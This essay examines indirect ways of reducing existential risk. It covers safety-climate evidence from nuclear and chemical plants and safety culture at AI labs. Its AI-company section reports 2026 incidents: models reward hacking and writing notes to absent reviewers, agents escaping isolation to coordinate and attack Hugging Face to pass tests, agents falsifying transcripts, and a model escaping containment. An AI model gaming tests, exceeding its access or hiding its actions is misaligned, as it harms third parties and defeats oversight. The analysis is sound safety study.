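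Ord's doubt about growth applies to other indirect work to the extent that the work resembles growth. Billions of people already affect growth, it speeds up dangerous and protective technologies alike, and nobody can direct it at a particular risk. Efforts to make the general public better informed have much the same problems. Work on safety culture at leading AI companies has fewer of them, because there are only a handful of these companies and their decisions directly affect one of the largest risks on Ord's list. The same is true of better advice for the few officials who would manage an AI emergency. Ord's doubt is therefore a strong objection to broad social improvement as a way of reducing existential risk. It is a much weaker objection to indirect work that focuses on the people whose decisions most directly affect the risk, though that work would still have to succeed.

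### AI as a risk factor for other catastrophes

Ord lists AI as an existential risk in its own right, mainly because a system more intelligent than people might take control of the future. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that much weaker systems could also increase total existential risk by making other catastrophes more likely. Their diagram links AI's effects on power and information to nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and unaligned AI.

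Governments that believe they are in an AI arms race may cooperate less, divert attention and money from other dangers, and become more likely to fight. Developers may also cut corners on safety, which could be catastrophic if they are still doing so when someone builds a much more capable system. On social media, recommendation algorithms that maximise engagement promote divisive and misleading material. This could reduce trust in public institutions, so that fewer people accept quarantine or vaccination in the next pandemic. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point to misinformation about COVID-19 as a warning. They also describe how AI surveillance could lead to a stable worldwide dictatorship, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

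These paths are plausible, and some of the early links were well documented by 2022. The later links are much less certain. Polarisation might stop a legislature from acting on a pandemic, but it might make no difference to whether the pandemic kills everyone. The diagram doesn't show how large each effect is. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also chose not to assess the net effect, and they acknowledge that AI could do much to help people deal with existential risks. By Ord's measure, AI is a risk factor only if total risk would be lower without it, even after accounting for the loss of benefits such as faster vaccine design. Their paper makes a good case for the more limited conclusion that current AI has harmful effects relevant to existential risk.

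### Catastrophe by accumulation

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a series of bad events. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, thinks this leaves out catastrophes that build up over time. On the *decisive* hypothesis, the danger from AI is an abrupt, large-scale event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock that a healthier society could have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

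Kasirzadeh describes the process in terms of systems analysis. A disturbance enters one part of a network, spreads along its connections, and grows through feedback until it pushes the whole system past a threshold. She focuses on the economy, politics and the military. Her thought experiment is set in 2040, when four problems each make the others harder to solve: fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, AI-driven networks of hijacked devices attack power grids, mass surveillance has spread to democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs.

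*Democratising Risk* similarly criticises the study of existential risk for relying on simplistic models built around individual threats. But Kasirzadeh and Ord disagree less than they seem to, because her scenario still ends with a triggering event, and Ord could call that event the catastrophe and everything before it risk factors. In practice, they disagree about where the risk comes from. If most of it builds up through ordinary social harms, then work on misinformation or job losses is existential safety work, and researchers who study only superintelligence overlook much of the risk.

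How much risk builds up this way depends on how strongly the disruptions reinforce each other. Suppose there are five, each with a 10% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all five happen is 1 in 100,000. If the first has a 10% chance and each one then gives the next a 50% chance, it is about 1 in 160. Kasirzadeh's feedback loops are an attempt to supply the correlation that Ord found missing from most stories about combined disasters. Wiblin suspected that people find such stories persuasive because detail makes them vivid, even though every added detail makes a story less probable. Ord replied that almost any argument can be dismissed by alleging a bias.

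Defenders of the accumulative hypothesis also have to explain why people wouldn't repair the damage. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, but she leaves open how to set the thresholds at which decline becomes dangerous. Shocks can also leave a society better prepared for the next one, which would make total collapse less likely. COVID-19 exposed serious failings in global institutions, as Ord notes, but it also led to advances in vaccine development.

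In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a different slow route, one that doesn't require any breakdown. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have reasons to keep the public reasonably content. Those reasons weaken as AI takes over more of the work. Voting and consumer choice may also give people less influence, and losses in one area may hasten losses in another, because economic power shapes politics and culture. Eventually people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system seizing it.

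One objection is that people would see this coming. If their AI systems are loyal and competent, they can ask those systems for advice, and at the start they will still have votes, property and the power to make laws. This is a strong objection to the idea that people would lose power without noticing. It is weaker if competition is the problem, because a company or country that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't, and everyone could understand the danger without being able to stop it. Oil-rich states offer some evidence on both sides. Governments funded by oil depend less on their taxpayers, and many of them are autocratic, but Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. If AI is similar, much depends on how strong a country's institutions are before its government stops needing its citizens' work.

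## Does safety climate predict accidents?

Leveson considers safety culture the most important thing to fix in order to reduce accidents. Since about 1980, psychologists have tested a related claim by asking workers how seriously their employers take safety and comparing the answers with accident records. Few diffuse factors have been studied with this much data. But most of the accidents in the data are ordinary workplace injuries, so applying the findings to disasters requires a further argument.

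### Culture, climate and questionnaires

*Safety culture* is the attitudes, beliefs and habits about safety that people in an organisation or field share. The nuclear industry adopted the term after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, when advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that formal procedures weren't enough without such a culture. *Safety climate* is workers' shared perception of how much their organisation values safety, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire.

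A plant can get a high safety climate score despite a serious weakness in its safety culture. Suppose its technicians all believe, perhaps without ever having put it into words, that an experienced person can tell when a check is unnecessary. If they answer a questionnaire about whether their managers care about safety, they will truthfully say yes, and the plant will score well. Many authors use the two terms interchangeably, and studies that report a number for "safety culture" have usually measured climate.

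Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, used a fairly typical questionnaire. They surveyed 2,876 people at 63 American nuclear power sites, 97% of those operating. Respondents rated 110 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the researchers kept 60 of them for their main analysis. One statement was "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals". Others concerned whether people were afraid to report their own mistakes, whether supervisors were available to answer questions, and whether training had taught people what they needed to know. Each site's score was the average of its staff's answers to the 60 statements, and the overall average was 5.61.

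A team's average score describes a shared climate only if its members largely agree. If one team of five answers 6, 6, 6, 5 and 5 and another answers 7, 7, 7, 4 and 3, both average 5.6, but the second team has no common view. Researchers often check agreement with an index that compares the spread of the answers with the spread expected from random answers. Perfect agreement scores 1, and 0.70 is a common minimum. The first team scores 0.93 and the second 0.05, so only the first team's average would be accepted as a measure of shared climate.

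Morrow and her co-authors checked this differently, by comparing variation within sites with variation between them. Their published figures imply that only about 6% of the variation in people's overall scores was between sites, and the rest was between colleagues at the same site. Colleagues clearly had quite different impressions of their site, but the site averages were still fairly stable because individual quirks tend to cancel out across 46 or so respondents.

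### How strong the link is

Cooper and Phillips (2004) complained in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* that researchers had struggled for 25 years to find evidence of a link between safety climate and safety performance. Many individual studies were too small to settle the matter. Over the next few years, several teams ran meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies to get a more reliable estimate.

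*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) pooled 90 studies of what makes people work safely and what prevents accidents. It reported the results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A negative correlation means that a better safety climate goes with fewer accidents, and zero means no relation. The correlation was −0.39 for groups of workers, such as teams or whole plants, but only −0.14 when individual workers' impressions of the climate were compared with their own accidents. The individual correlation is probably weaker partly because whether a particular worker gets hurt in a given year is largely a matter of chance, which affects a team's total less.

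Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two measures have in common, so −0.39 means that about 15% of the variation in groups' accident rates goes with variation in climate. It may be easier to picture choosing two teams at random and guessing that the one with the better climate has fewer accidents. If climate and accidents were unrelated, the guess would be right half the time. With a correlation of −0.39 it is right this often:

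1/2 + arcsin(0.39)/π ≈ 63%

The formula assumes that both measures follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true of accidents. A manager who used climate scores to pick the safer of two factories would do better than chance but would still be wrong more than a third of the time. The −0.39 was also strengthened to correct for the imprecision of questionnaires. Without that correction, the correlation is −0.34, and the manager would pick correctly 61% of the time.

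*Safety at Work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011) pooled 203 samples with over 186,000 workers to find which features of a job best explain safety outcomes. Among the features that help workers, a supportive environment explained the most in every industry examined. This gives some support to the idea that climate matters in many kinds of workplace, but "supportive environment" combines climate with leadership and help from colleagues, so the result doesn't isolate climate's contribution.

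### Which comes first?

Most of the studies that Christian and colleagues pooled measured safety climate and accidents at about the same time, so they don't show which one affects the other. Someone who saw a coworker lose a finger last month will probably rate the company's attitude to safety lower on a questionnaire. Accidents would then correlate with poor climate scores even if climate had no effect on accidents.

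Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated studies that counted injuries after the climate survey from studies that counted them before it. They left out studies in which the two periods might have overlapped. The table shows their results alongside the earlier ones.

| Meta-analysis | Whose climate | When injuries happened | Samples | Size | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
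| Christian and colleagues | Individuals | Mostly around the time of the survey | 27 | 27,639 workers | −0.14 |
| Christian and colleagues | Groups | Mostly around the time of the survey | 13 | 421 groups | −0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues | Individuals | Before the survey | 32 | 16,011 workers | −0.16 |
| Beus and colleagues | Groups | Before the survey | 10 | 251 groups | −0.29 |
| Beus and colleagues | Groups | After the survey | 11 | 448 groups | −0.24 |

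A group's climate was related to its past injuries (−0.29) at least as strongly as to its later injuries (−0.24), but with so few groups, the difference is too small to show that either direction is stronger. Sharon Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis found the opposite pattern, with −0.33 when climate came first and −0.22 when accidents did, but it combined individual and group studies, which makes the two figures hard to compare. It is reasonable to conclude that injuries and climate affect each other. Any study that surveys workers after the accidents and treats climate as the cause therefore probably exaggerates the effect of climate.

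The −0.24 is the most relevant figure for prevention. Of two teams, the one with the better climate would go on to have fewer injuries about 58% of the time. But this is an average across very different workplaces. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation could range from −0.65 in some settings to +0.18 in others, where a better score would go with more injuries. The correlation was more consistent for workers' views of their managers' commitment to safety, averaging −0.30 and ranging from −0.41 to −0.18. Climate scores predicted injuries less well when researchers counted the injuries over a longer period. That result comes from only 11 samples, but it makes sense because a company can change its managers or equipment within a year.

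Measuring climate before injuries still doesn't prove that climate causes them. A foundry is more dangerous than an office this year and will be next year too. If foundry workers give lower scores because they can see the danger, those scores will predict next year's injuries even if climate has no effect on them. Some questionnaires make this worse by including statements about how risky the job is. Beus and colleagues had four experts check the questionnaires for statements that didn't belong, and the experts often found ones about job risk. But in the studies that measured climate first, only about 4% of the statements didn't belong. Those statements therefore can't explain much of the −0.24, though real differences in danger between workplaces still might.

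Safety climate probably affects accidents through what people know, how motivated they are and how they then behave. Mark Griffin and Andrew Neal tested this by following hospital staff for five years. Morrow and colleagues report that group climate predicted motivation, motivation influenced behaviour, and behaviour predicted accidents in the following year, but climate did not directly predict the following year's accidents. This is only weak evidence against an effect, because a study of 33 hospital groups would probably miss a small one. If climate correlated at 0.5 with safe behaviour, and safe behaviour at −0.3 with accidents, the resulting correlation between climate and accidents would be only −0.15.

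### Missing injuries and biased answers

These studies also depend on somebody recording the injuries. A US government audit in 2009 suggested that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, because workers fear punishment or don't want to lose a bonus. This matters more because the proportion varies between employers. In a 2008 study of American construction companies, Tahira Probst and colleagues found that companies with a poor climate failed to report 81% of eligible injuries, compared with 47% for companies with a good one.

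At those rates, a company with a good climate and 100 injuries would report 53 of them, and a company with a poor climate and 200 injuries would report 38, so the more dangerous company would look safer. This under-reporting hides some of the benefit of a good climate, so the true link could be stronger than the published one. For the same reason, a company's recorded injuries may rise at first when its climate improves.

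*Shared-method bias* could exaggerate the link instead. It arises when researchers get both measures from the same people in the same way. For example, a worker who resents the company may give it low marks for safety and also remember more accidents. Christian and colleagues compared studies that asked workers about accidents with studies that used medical or official records. For groups, the correlation was −0.42 with records and −0.21 with workers' own accounts. The second figure comes from only two samples, but the link was also a little stronger with records for individuals. Shared-method bias therefore doesn't seem to explain the link between climate and accidents. It is a bigger worry for the stronger link between climate and safe behaviour, which was 0.49 for individuals, because nearly all of those studies asked workers about their own behaviour.

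### Changing the climate on purpose

The best test of whether safety climate prevents accidents is to improve it in some workplaces but not others and compare the results. This is possible only if managers can change it. A later meta-analysis, *How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019), sorts the influences on climate into features of the job and organisation, relations between people, and workers' personalities. Managers can do little about personalities, but they have a good deal of control over how supervisors treat their teams.

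Dov Zohar, the psychologist who introduced the concept of safety climate, ran a 2002 trial with groups of equipment maintenance workers. Interviewers regularly asked workers about recent conversations with their supervisors, and the supervisors received weekly feedback on how often safety had come up. The supervisors' own managers saw the same information and used it to make clear that safety had priority. Supervisors who got the feedback began to talk about safety more often, and those in the comparison groups did not. In the groups with feedback, minor injuries fell, more workers wore earplugs, and safety climate scores rose.

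In a randomised trial in 2014, Zohar and Tal Polachek gave supervisors two feedback sessions over 12 weeks about how they combined safety and productivity in everyday conversations. Climate scores and the results of independent safety audits both improved, while neither changed in the comparison group. The audit results are reassuring because they didn't depend on the opinions of workers who might have noticed the intervention, but they don't measure how often accidents happened.

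These trials are much better evidence of cause than any correlation, and they show that managers can change climate quickly and cheaply. They don't quite show that the change in climate reduced injuries. The supervisors in the first trial changed their behaviour, which could have made workers more careful and also raised the climate scores, even if climate itself had no effect on injuries. This hardly matters to a company, which gets fewer injuries either way, but anyone who hopes to copy the result elsewhere needs to know whether to work on supervisors' habits or on everyone's general attitude. PNNL, a US government laboratory, reviewed research on safety culture programmes for the nuclear regulator and called for more attention to how organisations create and strengthen their cultures.

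The evidence that safety climate predicts common accidents is reasonably good. Workplaces with better climates tend to have fewer injuries, including in studies that measured climate before the injuries occurred, and at least one trial reduced minor injuries by changing how supervisors behaved. The effect is probably modest and varies a great deal between workplaces.

### From injuries to explosions

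A nuclear plant may operate for decades without a serious accident, so researchers study smaller events that might be warning signs. One example is a *scram*, an immediate shutdown of the reactor, often in response to something unexpected. An earlier review for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, had found that evidence on culture and safe operation was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones. To fill this gap, Morrow and colleagues compared each site's average score on a survey from the summer of 2010 with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011.

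| Measure | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Human error rate | −0.36 | −0.22 (not significant) |
| Safety allegations made to the regulator | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Injury rate among staff | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

The scores were significantly related to six of the 11 measures in 2010 and seven in 2011, but only three measures were significant in both years. The 2010 figures include events from before the survey, so they may partly reflect the effect of trouble at a plant on its workers' opinions. The 2011 figures avoid that problem, but they could still reflect workers' knowledge that their plant is badly maintained and has problems every year. The allegations are also a doubtful test, because employees who distrust their managers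 are likely both to rate them poorly in a survey and to complain to the regulator. The scrams are stronger evidence, since a reactor's shutdown doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the management.

In 2010, safety climate was clearly related to scrams but unrelated to the injury rate. A plant can evidently be good at preventing injuries without being good at running its reactor, or the reverse. Engineers distinguish personal safety from *process safety*, which means keeping dangerous materials and energy under control. A fall from a ladder is a personal injury, while a leak that fills a refinery with flammable vapour is a process accident and can kill everyone nearby.

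BP confused personal safety with process safety at its refinery in Texas City. On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, investigated BP's five American refineries and reported in 2007. BP had worked hard to improve personal safety and had succeeded, but the panel concluded that it had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable too.

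Researchers have mainly checked safety climate questionnaires against personal injuries, so most climate research leaves a gap on process accidents. Helmets and handrails prevent many personal injuries, and colleagues can easily see when someone isn't using them. Process accidents have causes such as corroded pipes, faulty instruments and postponed maintenance, which few workers are in a position to notice. Payne et al. (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, studied the chemical industry with a climate measure designed for process safety, on the theory that climate should both predict process incidents and respond to them. The Baker panel surveyed process safety culture at BP's refineries and found weaknesses, but only after the explosion, so the survey couldn't show whether earlier answers would have predicted it.

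### A good survey before a near-disaster

On 28 November 2004, gas from a well began leaking from the seabed beneath Snorre A, a Norwegian oil platform. A spark could have set the gas on fire under the platform. Helicopters evacuated most of the roughly 200 people on board, while a small crew stayed behind and stopped the flow. Nobody died, but the Norwegian regulator considered it one of the most serious incidents ever in the country's waters.

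The platform's workers had given favourable answers to a safety culture survey before the incident. Stian Antonsen (2009) compared those answers with what investigators found afterwards. The investigators described poor planning, weak risk assessment and a failure to follow procedures, and considered these problems part of how people on the platform normally worked. Antonsen concluded that such surveys are poor at predicting whether an organisation is prone to major accidents. Workers may have described how they thought things ought to be, or been so used to bad habits that they no longer noticed them. The technicians who trusted experienced people to skip checks would have had the same problem.

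Snorre A is only one platform, and a link as weak as −0.24 is consistent with many serious incidents at workplaces with good scores. The investigators also knew about the near-disaster, and people who look for cultural problems after one will usually find some. They might have found similar problems on a platform where nothing had gone wrong. But Antonsen's comparison shows that a favourable survey is weak evidence that a workplace is safe from disaster.

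Hindsight is a problem for studies of disasters too. The US National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) identified the lack of a strong nuclear safety culture as an important contributing factor. The committee may well be right, since it could examine the accident in far more detail than any questionnaire allows. But to estimate how much a weak culture raises the risk, researchers would also need to know how many plants with an equally weak culture never had an accident.

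A trial can't realistically answer the question either. Suppose a typical plant has a serious accident once in every 1,000 years of operation, and a programme to improve its safety climate halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, researchers would need nearly 50,000 years of operation with the programme and as many without it. The world's 400 or so nuclear reactors would take more than two centuries to accumulate the combined total.

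The case that culture prevents rare disasters therefore rests on investigations of past accidents, links with lesser events such as emergency reactor shutdowns, and the plausible idea that people who feel free to report problems will report serious ones too. This makes it reasonable to think that culture matters, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of how much. It also suggests that bad survey results are more useful to managers than good ones. Managers have a specific problem to investigate if many workers say they are afraid to admit mistakes, but they still need to inspect the equipment even if everyone says that safety comes first.

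## Safety culture in AI companies and research

Efforts to make AI developers more careful mainly target what AI researchers regard as good work and how managers run particular companies. Supporters of indirect work hope that research can change researchers' standards by making safety problems easier to measure and more rewarding to study. Changing a company is mostly up to its managers, and a series of incidents in 2026 offers some evidence of how managers at two leading companies treat warnings.

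### From a benchmark to a norm

In 2022, supporters complained that many machine learning researchers were dismissive when anyone raised safety. The supporters doubted that more warnings would help, because leading researchers mostly choose problems that interest them and tend to ignore critics who have contributed little to the field. They wanted to give researchers interesting, well-defined safety problems instead.

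One such problem is *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by finding the answers online. Until someone measures it, a worried researcher can offer only anecdotes. A benchmark can count how often each model does this. A student can then try to lower that rate and publish the result, even with no opinion about human extinction. If enough papers report the rate, reviewers start to ask for it, and a company that leaves it out when launching a model has to explain why. Other people can then see that the company is neglecting the problem.

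Each step is plausible, but the process could stall at any of them. Students may focus on raising the score and forget what it was for, and a company may publish a bad result and release the model anyway. Testing the whole sequence would require comparing fields that acquired a benchmark with similar fields that didn't, which is hard because fields differ in so many other ways.

The effect of measurement is easier to see inside a company. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it didn't notice one model's tendency to reward hack until late in training. Its engineers then built detection tools, which grew from a handful of classifiers to an automated review of every training environment (roughly, a task with its setting and scoring rule). In February 2026 they saw a newer model addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks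 that had no reviewer, and rolled back three days of training. By spring the company was producing environments faster than it could check them, so in April it froze all changes for about a month. Staff flagged over 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them.

Measurement evidently gave managers a reason to stop work. But Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. Anthropic also made these measurements itself, so the case doesn't show how much published research changes the companies that read it.

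### What has to go right inside a company

When an engineer sees a model do something alarming, her warning can fail to have any effect for several reasons. She needs time to investigate, which depends on how many people her team has and what its leaders reward. She also needs someone to tell who will pass the news on. If a manager buries it, she needs a way to go over his head without losing her job. Hendrycks and colleagues list the suppression of internal concerns among the ways an AI company could cause a catastrophe. Finally, somebody must have the authority to stop the work and be willing to use it.

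Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, interviewed eight people who dealt with the possible harms of AI systems, including a safety lead at a self-driving car company and several consultants. Formal hazard analysis was mostly limited to regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. Elsewhere, people often skipped it because it took too long, and some organisations avoided looking for hazards so that nobody could later blame them for knowing about them. One interviewee said that engineers withheld details from a safety team they considered not "technical enough". Another described a company that paid a bonus to employees who reported a possible failure that later occurred. A consultant complained that some clients analysed hazards mainly to placate newer staff.

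These answers show what can go wrong, but eight interviews can't show how common it is. The researchers approached 37 people, and those who declined may have worked in more secretive companies. The study is from 2022 and didn't focus on the companies that build the most capable models. A better test would be to give staff at several such companies a validated safety climate questionnaire and compare the scores with later incidents, as Morrow and colleagues did for nuclear plants. It is unclear whether anyone has done this, so the most informative evidence about the leading developers comes from what they did when things went wrong.

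### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. It ran them as *agents*, which carry out long tasks without human direction, and meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. But about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to get passing scores on the test, which included many tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

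The test was a safety measure, since OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI had switched off some of the protections its customers get so that it could measure the models' full abilities. A benchmark that measures a danger can thus create another danger if the people running it don't take enough care.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. The table draws on its blog post and on OpenAI's longer technical report.

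| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | The significance didn't reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | An outage caused by the agents, and signs of a serious break-in | Staff rebuilt the affected service, and testing resumed on 7 July |
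| 19 July | Another security alert, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended | Staff stopped the test and began a wider investigation |

Anthropic checked its records after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking security tests in an outside evaluator's environment, which someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. The instructions included a statement that the models had no internet access, and Anthropic thinks this may have led them to doubt that the systems they reached were real. It also blames the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow goal.

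Both companies then slowed some of their work. Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. OpenAI paused training again after another of its models got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026).

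### Why the companies acted

A company with a working safety culture responds to warnings before they turn into accidents. The best evidence of this is what Anthropic did in the spring, before it knew of any of its incidents. It froze its training environments, moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new product features, and set criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old work. These decisions were expensive, and no public scandal had forced them. Anthropic also had a commercial motive, because it was protecting a valuable model from theft. But a company may be safer when caution serves its own interests than when it relies on goodwill.

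Anthropic suspects that its spring clean-up of faulty training environments prevented worse incidents. To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's ordinary models didn't misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that heavy exposure to faulty environments is harmful, but not what would have happened without the clean-up, because only a minority of the training environments would then have been faulty.

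The spring effort also had a large gap. Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. US Rep. Casar's office points out in a follow-up letter to the company that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. In a separate assessment, Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. In August, the company also disclosed that it had left its bioweapon filters off for contractors for eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Disclosing this was a sign of openness, but a company that checked its safeguards regularly should have noticed much sooner.

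OpenAI's record looks more reactive. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's own account as one of missed warnings and failures to act. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, yet OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the outage eight days later did not. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't applied it to these tests. It says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because its researchers had by then improved the software using what they learnt from the incident.

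The June decision looks worse in hindsight than it may have at the time. Judging it fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had been harmless. If staff were used to false alarms, as the workers at Bhopal were, the fault lay more with the alarm system than with whoever was on call that night.

In June, someone needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI has since changed the rule, and for the most severe alerts it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is probably the most important cultural change in OpenAI's plan, because it makes pausing the default for a tired employee at night. The September escape shows that the new safeguards were still incomplete, but OpenAI's decision to pause again so soon suggests that it has become more willing to stop.

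Outside pressure explains some of the timing. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it private. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. By the time the companies announced their longer pauses, politicians and the press were watching closely. But pressure can't explain Anthropic's decisions in the spring, and OpenAI stopped the July test because of its own alert. Pressure can also help create a lasting safety culture. Airlines became careful partly because regulators and passengers insisted on it, and they have kept those habits.

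Outsiders have had little chance to settle the question. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest independent account of the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, and Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the scope of their work excluded the company's own investigation and planned fixes. They acknowledge that worry about deterring companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting decisions. Their work is strong evidence about the agents' behavior but hardly covers the managers' conduct.

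### Speaking up

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the researchers say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, and that the firings have frightened their former colleagues. OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and says it is finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

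The public evidence doesn't show who is right, but the effect on safety culture depends on what the remaining staff believe. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, a researcher who can't see the evidence may decide that talking to METR is too risky and keep quiet about something important. Clear rules about what staff may tell outside researchers would reduce that fear, and so would independent review of such dismissals.

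In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of how it contains and monitors its models, with a section on incident response and disclosure. A written policy is a useful start, but staff will learn more from how the company treats the next person who raises an alarm.

### How far nuclear power and aviation are a guide

Much of what went wrong would be familiar to an accident investigator from another industry. One team saw a warning that another team needed, a safeguard covered only some operations, and work resumed before anyone understood the problem. Understanding these failures doesn't require new theories about AI, and the usual remedies, such as clear reporting lines and firm authority to stop work, apply directly.

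The comparison is weaker for remedies that depend on time. A reactor's design may stay much the same for decades, so its operators can learn its weaknesses and write procedures that stay valid. Anthropic's reviewers fell behind within months because the number of training environments grew quickly. One of Martelaro and colleagues' interviewees similarly complained that a team has to start reviewing again as soon as it finishes.

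Nuclear power and aviation also have regulators who can insist on answers, while OpenAI decided what its outside investigators could examine. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, an online copy of the METR report, wanted outsiders to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to interview staff and run the models themselves. Interviews would help most with questions about culture, since transcripts of what agents did don't show why a manager let them continue.

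AI companies have one advantage over airlines in that they can record nearly everything an agent does, often including its written reasoning, and can rerun a model in similar conditions to see whether it misbehaves again. Small failures are also becoming common enough to study. But these records are less trustworthy than a flight recorder's because the agents being investigated can falsify them. Many of the agents at OpenAI looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

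Agents also act faster than people can meet to decide on a response. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, over 50 agents had joined and posted more than a thousand messages. Even a 30-minute deadline may be too long, and OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically. TechSpot reports that the company's kill switch failed during the September escape, so automation needs as much testing as any other safeguard. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) adds that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

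If software takes over the decision to stop, people will have to be cautious earlier, when they decide which tests to monitor, how sensitive to make the alarms, and whether a team with a deadline may switch them off. Managers at Bhopal faced the same kind of decision about their temperature alarm.

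## Better collective reasoning as protection

In the summer of 2026, some of OpenAI's staff knew that its agents were using an improvised message board, but the leaders who handled an outage a week later did not. Warnings can also fail to reach decision-makers in governments, where they must pass through far more people. Some supporters of indirect safety work therefore want to improve how whole societies gather, judge and use information. They hope this would help with many dangers at once, including unforeseen ones from AI.

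### What epistemic security means

*Epistemic security* is a society's ability to avert threats to the processes that produce, distribute and assess reliable information. Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) studied it in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*. They held workshops on imaginary but plausible crises to learn what would stop a democracy from reaching a timely decision and acting on it together.

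*Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) gives the example of a British bank panic in which banking apps fail, queues form at cash machines, and deepfake reports spread online while the Treasury holds emergency talks. Suppose the Treasury knows the banks are sound and says so. Media literacy might not stop the panic, because people who have learnt to distrust what they see online may distrust the announcement too. Individual rationality might not stop it either. Anyone who expects everyone else to withdraw their money has good reason to withdraw first, so a bank can fail even though each customer reasoned sensibly. An AI model with accurate information about the banks would help only if people consulted it, believed it and expected others to do the same.

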